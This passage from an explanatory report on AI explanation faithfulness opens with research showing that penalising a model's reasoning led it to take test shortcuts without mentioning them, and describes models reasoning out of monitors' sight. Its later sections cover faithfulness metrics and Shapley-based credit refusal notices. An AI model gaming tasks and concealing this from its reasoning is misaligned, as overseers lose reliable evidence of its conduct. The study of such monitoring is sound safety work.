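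During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions, although it comes from only two runs.

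The penalty had this effect because a model can avoid it either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty and cannot favour the first over the second. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is fairly good evidence before such training that the model took none, but it is weaker evidence afterwards, because the training makes the model less likely to mention a shortcut whether or not it took one.

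Suppose half of all solutions take a shortcut, and the reasoning behind the other half never mentions one. If the reasoning leaves out 11.2% of the shortcuts taken, a solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut has a 10% chance (0.112/1.112) of containing one. If it leaves out 36.4%, the chance is 27% (0.364/1.364).

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned of this problem in 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Google now cites its own episode as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but that policy may not be enough to protect the evidence. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved puzzles and lost points each time a certain word appeared in its final output. The penalty applied only to the final output, but it could still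 change the reasoning because the output depends on the text before it. Reasoning that avoids the word tends to lead to an output that avoids it too, and training then reinforces both.

Rewarding disclosure causes a similar difficulty. Training a model to mention planted cues will probably raise its disclosure rate for cues of that kind, but that rate is then weak evidence of how often the model discloses other influences. An investigator should therefore ask which rewards and penalties could have affected the reasoning, and test the model with cues absent from its training.

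### Reasoning that models do not write down

A chain of thought can become less informative even if the developer does nothing to change it, because newer models need it less. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models the institute had tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes.

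The institute also found that recent models are better at controlling what their written reasoning contains when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. It did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

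OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to a network's architecture also improve this ability. Later training by reward, and training on text from other models, can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

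An investigator can check how much a model relies on written reasoning for her task by comparing its accuracy with and without it. If the model solves 90% of the problems with reasoning and 20% without, most of its successes depend on something in the text. If the figures are 96% and 95%, the text may be accurate, but the model could have done nearly as well without it. She should repeat the comparison for each new version of the model, since a newer version may not need written reasoning for a task that an older one did.

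### Why written reasoning is still worth reading

Baker and colleagues found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching reward hacking than one with access only to the model's actions and outputs. The monitor can be less capable than the model it monitors. In their experiments, GPT-4o successfully monitored o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model.

A model's written reasoning can also point to an influence that nobody thought to test. If a model writes that it will fit its program to the expected test results, the investigator can look for those results in the code and change the tests to see whether the program fails. This lead is useful even if the model mentions only some of its shortcuts, because she can confirm it without trusting the account. If the reasoning mentions nothing suspicious, she still has to examine the outputs.

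Longer tasks also help monitoring, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything may still need to write during a task that takes days. 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's view that monitoring remains useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI also says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The mixed results for internal tools in AuditBench are consistent with this.

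## Choosing evaluation criteria for a given use

Different tests of an explanation may disagree. A model's stated reason can pass a test in which an investigator edits the input, even though the model never mentions a cue she planted. The ranking of two attributions can reverse when she switches from one removal score to another. She then has to decide which result matters for her purpose.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) offers a framework for choosing evaluation criteria. It covers explanations of a single output that either score the input features or select some of them.

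### Three choices behind every faithfulness score

Shanklin and colleagues write each faithfulness score in one form:

faithfulness of e = A[ ℓ( s(x), s(x′) ) ], over altered inputs x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the original input and s is the model's score. The evaluator chooses ν, which sets the altered inputs to compare with the original and how often to use each; ℓ, which determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour; and A, which combines the results into one number. The table shows these choices for five of the eight evaluation scores in the analysis.

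| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The output changes by the amount the attribution predicts | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | The output falls further for sets with higher total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The output falls | One comparison |
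| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features disturbed, a few more each time | The output falls | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | The output stays high | One comparison |

Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve reward the same model response and differ only in the altered inputs they use. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in both the inputs and the response they reward. Tests that change the model itself, such as ROAR, cannot be described by their altered inputs and rewarded response alone.

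### One requirement, incompletely specified

Measures can disagree for three reasons. People may dispute the concept, as they do with fairness. They may agree on the concept but define it precisely in different ways for different uses. Or they may try to measure the same quantity but with different errors, as with two thermometers in one room. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores disagree mainly because researchers have defined one shared requirement precisely in different ways.

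Their argument relies partly on the form that the scores have in common. Every score they analyse checks an explanation against the model's own outputs, so they all use the same standard of accuracy. The common form also reproduces each score's rankings exactly, so measurement error cannot explain the differences between scores.

They also argue that an explanation can't be judged accurate or inaccurate until someone decides what it claims. For example, if a method selects the word "superb" from a film review, this could mean that the prediction would weaken without the word, or that the word alone would be enough to produce it.

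The argument from the explanations is stronger. The standard of accuracy is shared partly because the framework includes only scores that compare the model's outputs on original and altered inputs. Researchers who think a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation have a different standard, and the framework leaves out their tests. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and selected features, so people who study circuits may still disagree about the concept itself.

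If no score is correct for every purpose, an evaluator has to justify her choice of criteria based on the setting. She can appeal to what the explanation is meant to explain, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test this approach on US lending. Under a 1976 law, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice that either gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rule (*Interp 9*) requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is in effect a demand for faithfulness. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help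 her.

In 2025 the CFPB withdrew guidance that had explicitly applied this duty to complex algorithms, but the duty remains, even after a 2026 change to the rule. Requiring lenders to state their grounds is meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their record or correct a mistake in it.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for finding the reasons. They worked at Wells Fargo, a US bank that later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

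1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group closely related features, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and average each factor's effect on the score over every possible order.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The averages are Shapley values, and they add up to the difference between the two scores. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will default.

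In an illustration that uses simulated data, the model refuses any applicant with a predicted risk above 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference profile. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59.4% of the difference in log-odds, and recent credit inquiries for 36.2%.

Shanklin and colleagues found a faithfulness score that ranks notices of equal length exactly as this procedure does. The evaluator replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. A notice scores well if the predicted risk falls further when the replaced group contains more of the factors named in the notice. The bank's own choice always gets the top score, so the score cannot test the procedure independently. It is useful because it makes the procedure's choices explicit, so that someone can ask for each to be justified.

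### What the setting settles and what it leaves open

In lending, there is good reason to choose a reference applicant who only just qualifies. The lender's notice has to give the reasons it refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how she fell short of the standard. The official interpretation accepts a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. It also accepts a comparison with all applicants, so lenders may use a close reference but don't have to.

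In the Wells Fargo illustration, the applicant's log-odds were −0.88, the cut-off was −1.10 and the reference was −4.12. She missed the cut-off by 0.22, but the procedure divided up her 3.24 difference from the reference, so about 93% of what it explained was the distance between the cut-off and a very safe borrower. Nair and colleagues discuss closer references, and their procedure works with any of them.

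Even when an applicant is compared only with people who narrowly passed, the choice of comparison group can change the leading reason for the decision. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The leading reason was delinquency when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. It was revolving credit use when the comparison was with narrowly passing people who had more similar delinquency records and used 27% of their revolving credit on average. The applicant and the model were the same in both comparisons. Shapley's formula does not determine which group to use, so a lender could choose the group that gave the answer it preferred.

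Sudjianto and Burakov also warn against confusing a reason for refusal with evidence about default. Suppose the default rate is 10% among people whose records otherwise match an applicant's, and 20% among those who also use revolving credit as the applicant does. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the applicant's use of revolving credit is strong evidence of risk. But in a notice, the lender has to explain the difference in scores, and a factor's share of that difference may be large or small regardless of how much evidence it adds.

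The treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
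| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for her credit use, the notice would also give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual effects does not always work. If either factor alone were enough for the penalty of 4, neither would get any credit, as with the nodes of the A OR B network. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open and ask anyone who uses Shapley shares to explain why a factor's share of the difference should decide whether the applicant is told about it. The law requires the principal reasons but does not define how to divide a joint effect. In this example, a notice with four reasons would avoid the problem by naming every factor, but real models often have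 more factors than a notice can usefully list.

### Lists of criteria

Faithfulness is only one of the properties that researchers have proposed for a good explanation. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim classified evaluations by whether they involve real users doing real tasks, laypeople doing simpler tasks, or no people, in which case a formula replaces human judgement. Evaluations without people take the least effort, and most later lists of criteria focus on them.

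Nauta and colleagues published a widely used list of properties, the Co-12, in 2023. In *Unifying VXAI* (2026), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues compiled VXAI, the largest recent catalogue of metrics, from 362 publications. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups and judged which of seven properties each group measures. The table matches the Co-12 properties with these seven by what each property concerns.

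| Concern | VXAI | Co-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth to the model | Fidelity | Correctness, completeness |
| Stability | Continuity (across similar cases), consistency (across repeated runs) | Continuity, consistency |
| Brevity | Parsimony | Compactness, covariate complexity |
| Agreement with human expectations | Plausibility | Coherence, contrastivity |
| Presentation and the needs of a particular user | Left out | Composition, confidence, context, controllability |
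| Practicality | Coverage, efficiency | None |

Only the first row concerns whether the explanation is true. A method that ignored the model and gave "income" as the reason for every loan decision would produce explanations that were brief, instant, available for every case and identical on every run, and most people would find them plausible. It would do well on six of the seven VXAI properties, and only a test of fidelity would detect the problem.

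The other properties can conflict with accuracy. If a model applies different rules to people under 25, it may refuse two applicants born a week apart for different reasons. Accurate explanations of the two refusals would then differ sharply, which would lower their continuity score.

Of the 41 groups of metrics in Dembinsky and colleagues' catalogue, 18 measure fidelity directly and three do so partly, more than for any other property. They advise evaluators to start from the type of explanation, pick the properties that matter for their purpose, and prioritize fidelity if in doubt. They also recommend using several complementary metrics and comparing the results with random explanations, because few metrics have an agreed threshold for a good score. They did not test the metrics. The catalogue is least helpful for language models' accounts of their reasons, because only two of the groups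 had been used on explanations written in ordinary language.

Some metrics are weak evidence of an explanation method's quality. One group scores a method by its agreement with another method, often SHAP. DFKI, the German research centre that maintains the online catalogue of these metrics, notes the criticism that the two methods may share a bias, as LIME and SHAP do when both credit a suppressor variable. Averaging many metrics into one score is also risky, because high stability can offset low fidelity.

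### Where to start: four positions

Researchers also disagree about what should come first when developing or choosing a method. Haufe and colleagues would start with a formal definition of correctness. They point out that the paper that introduced LIME never defined which features the method should highlight, so the algorithm in effect defines the problem it solves. They consider it premature to make such a method more stable or more popular with users, since it may only produce wrong explanations more consistently. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, turn that into a mathematical problem, and only then design a method, analyse it and test it against known answers. Agreeing on the definition is difficult, however. Their own minimum requirement, that an important feature must be associated with the target, excludes dependences that an engineer may need to know about.

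*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as statistical estimates. Its best argument is that people with different purposes can still be held to the same standard of evidence. Once a researcher has fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, which explanation fits best is a matter of fact. She can then report her uncertainty about it as in any other science. The paper acknowledges that someone could choose questions to suit a favoured explanation, but it requires only that she state which questions she chose, so careful estimation does not make up for a badly chosen question. The paper does not apply its standard to exploratory work, which produces hypotheses for later testing, or to studies of what users understand.

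A third approach is to judge explanations by how well they help people do a task. If doctors catch more of a model's errors with an explanation than without it, the explanation is useful for that task, and only a test with doctors can establish this. But people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. Users may also adopt an explanation's errors, so Haufe and colleagues do not accept a practical benefit as proof of correctness. A study can guard against some of these problems by giving one group explanations taken from a randomised model. If that group does equally well, the benefit did not come from information about the trained model.

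In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for making high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to read. Such a model is its own explanation, so there is no need to check whether a separate explanation matches it. Dembinsky and colleagues cite researchers who recommend first training a simple model on the same data, and preferring it if it performs about as well as the more complex one.

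Haufe and colleagues object that people misread simple models too, because a large weight may belong to a suppressor variable. The same weight would have a different function if the features were independent, so the reader also has to know how the features are related in the data. Haufe and colleagues concede that a model with few features leaves less to investigate.

Their objection refutes the idea that a simple model needs no interpretation, but it applies mainly to claims about the data. Anyone can still calculate exactly how a linear model's score would respond to a new input. For credit notices, a model that adds up separate points has a further advantage, because it has no joint effects to divide among factors. Each factor's share is the difference between the points the applicant and the reference receive for it, though the lender still has to justify the choice of reference.

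For a notice to applicants, the formal definition has to come first, because evaluators need to know what a factor's share is a share of before they can estimate it or find out whether applicants benefit from knowing it.

### A validation record

A written record helps keep a claim together with its evidence. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed a form covering a method's technical requirements, how people interact with it, its usability, its security and the studies that validated it. They recommend stating whether each entry describes the algorithm in theory or a particular implementation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting each finding's target, remaining error, uncertainty, rival explanations, null models and scope. For someone checking a decision, a record for a single claim is more useful than one for a whole method, because a method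 can be right about one claim and wrong about another.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 15 points for each missed payment in the past year and half a point for each percent of her card limit she is using. It subtracts 2 points for each year of credit history and adds 14 if she is using more than 80% of her limit and has less than two years of history. The lender refuses anyone with more than 50 points.

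The applicant has two missed payments, uses 90% of her limit and has one year of history, so she scores 30 + 45 − 2 + 14 = 87. The reference has one missed payment, uses 80% and has three years of history, so it scores 49. The Shapley shares of the 38-point difference are 15 for missed payments, 12 for card use and 11 for history. The lender gives missed payments as the main reason in its notice. An auditor who can query the model but has not seen its formula checks that claim.

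| Entry | What to record | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement under test, and whether it concerns the model, the data or the world | Missed payments are the main reason the model scored this applicant worse than people it only just approved. This concerns the model. |
| Access | What the investigator observed, on which inputs and which version | Queries to one dated version, with all inputs and scores saved |
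| Error | Sampling error, and the error left when sampling is no longer a problem | No sampling error for this reference, because she ran all eight combinations of the two people's values. The shares misstate the effect of four of the six partial replacements by 7 points. |
| Rival explanations | Other explanations that fit, and what would separate them | Replacing one factor alone lowers the score by 19 for card use, 18 for history and 15 for missed payments, so card use comes first on this ranking. |
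| Null models | What the method reports when the mechanism is absent | She repeats the analysis with missed payments fixed at one in every query. Their share falls to zero, as it should. |
| Held-out test | Predictions on cases not used to form the explanation | Missed payments lead against a second narrowly approved person (30 of 41 points) but get no share against a third, where card use leads (22 of 37). |
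| Scope | What the evidence supports, and for which cases | Missed payments have the largest share against the lender's chosen reference, but not against narrowly approved people in general. The record does not cover other applicants, later versions or the risk of default. |

The second approved person has no missed payments, uses her full limit and has two years of history. The third has two missed payments, like the applicant, but uses 60% of the limit and has five years of history. The claim in the notice was too broad, even though the method passed the null test and calculated every share correctly.

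The auditor's queries also suggest a better notice. Replacing any two of the applicant's three factors with the reference's values leaves her with at least 53 points, so she would still be refused. Only replacing all three brings her below the cut-off. The lender could name all three without exceeding the four reasons the CFPB considers useful, and it would not have to defend a ranking.
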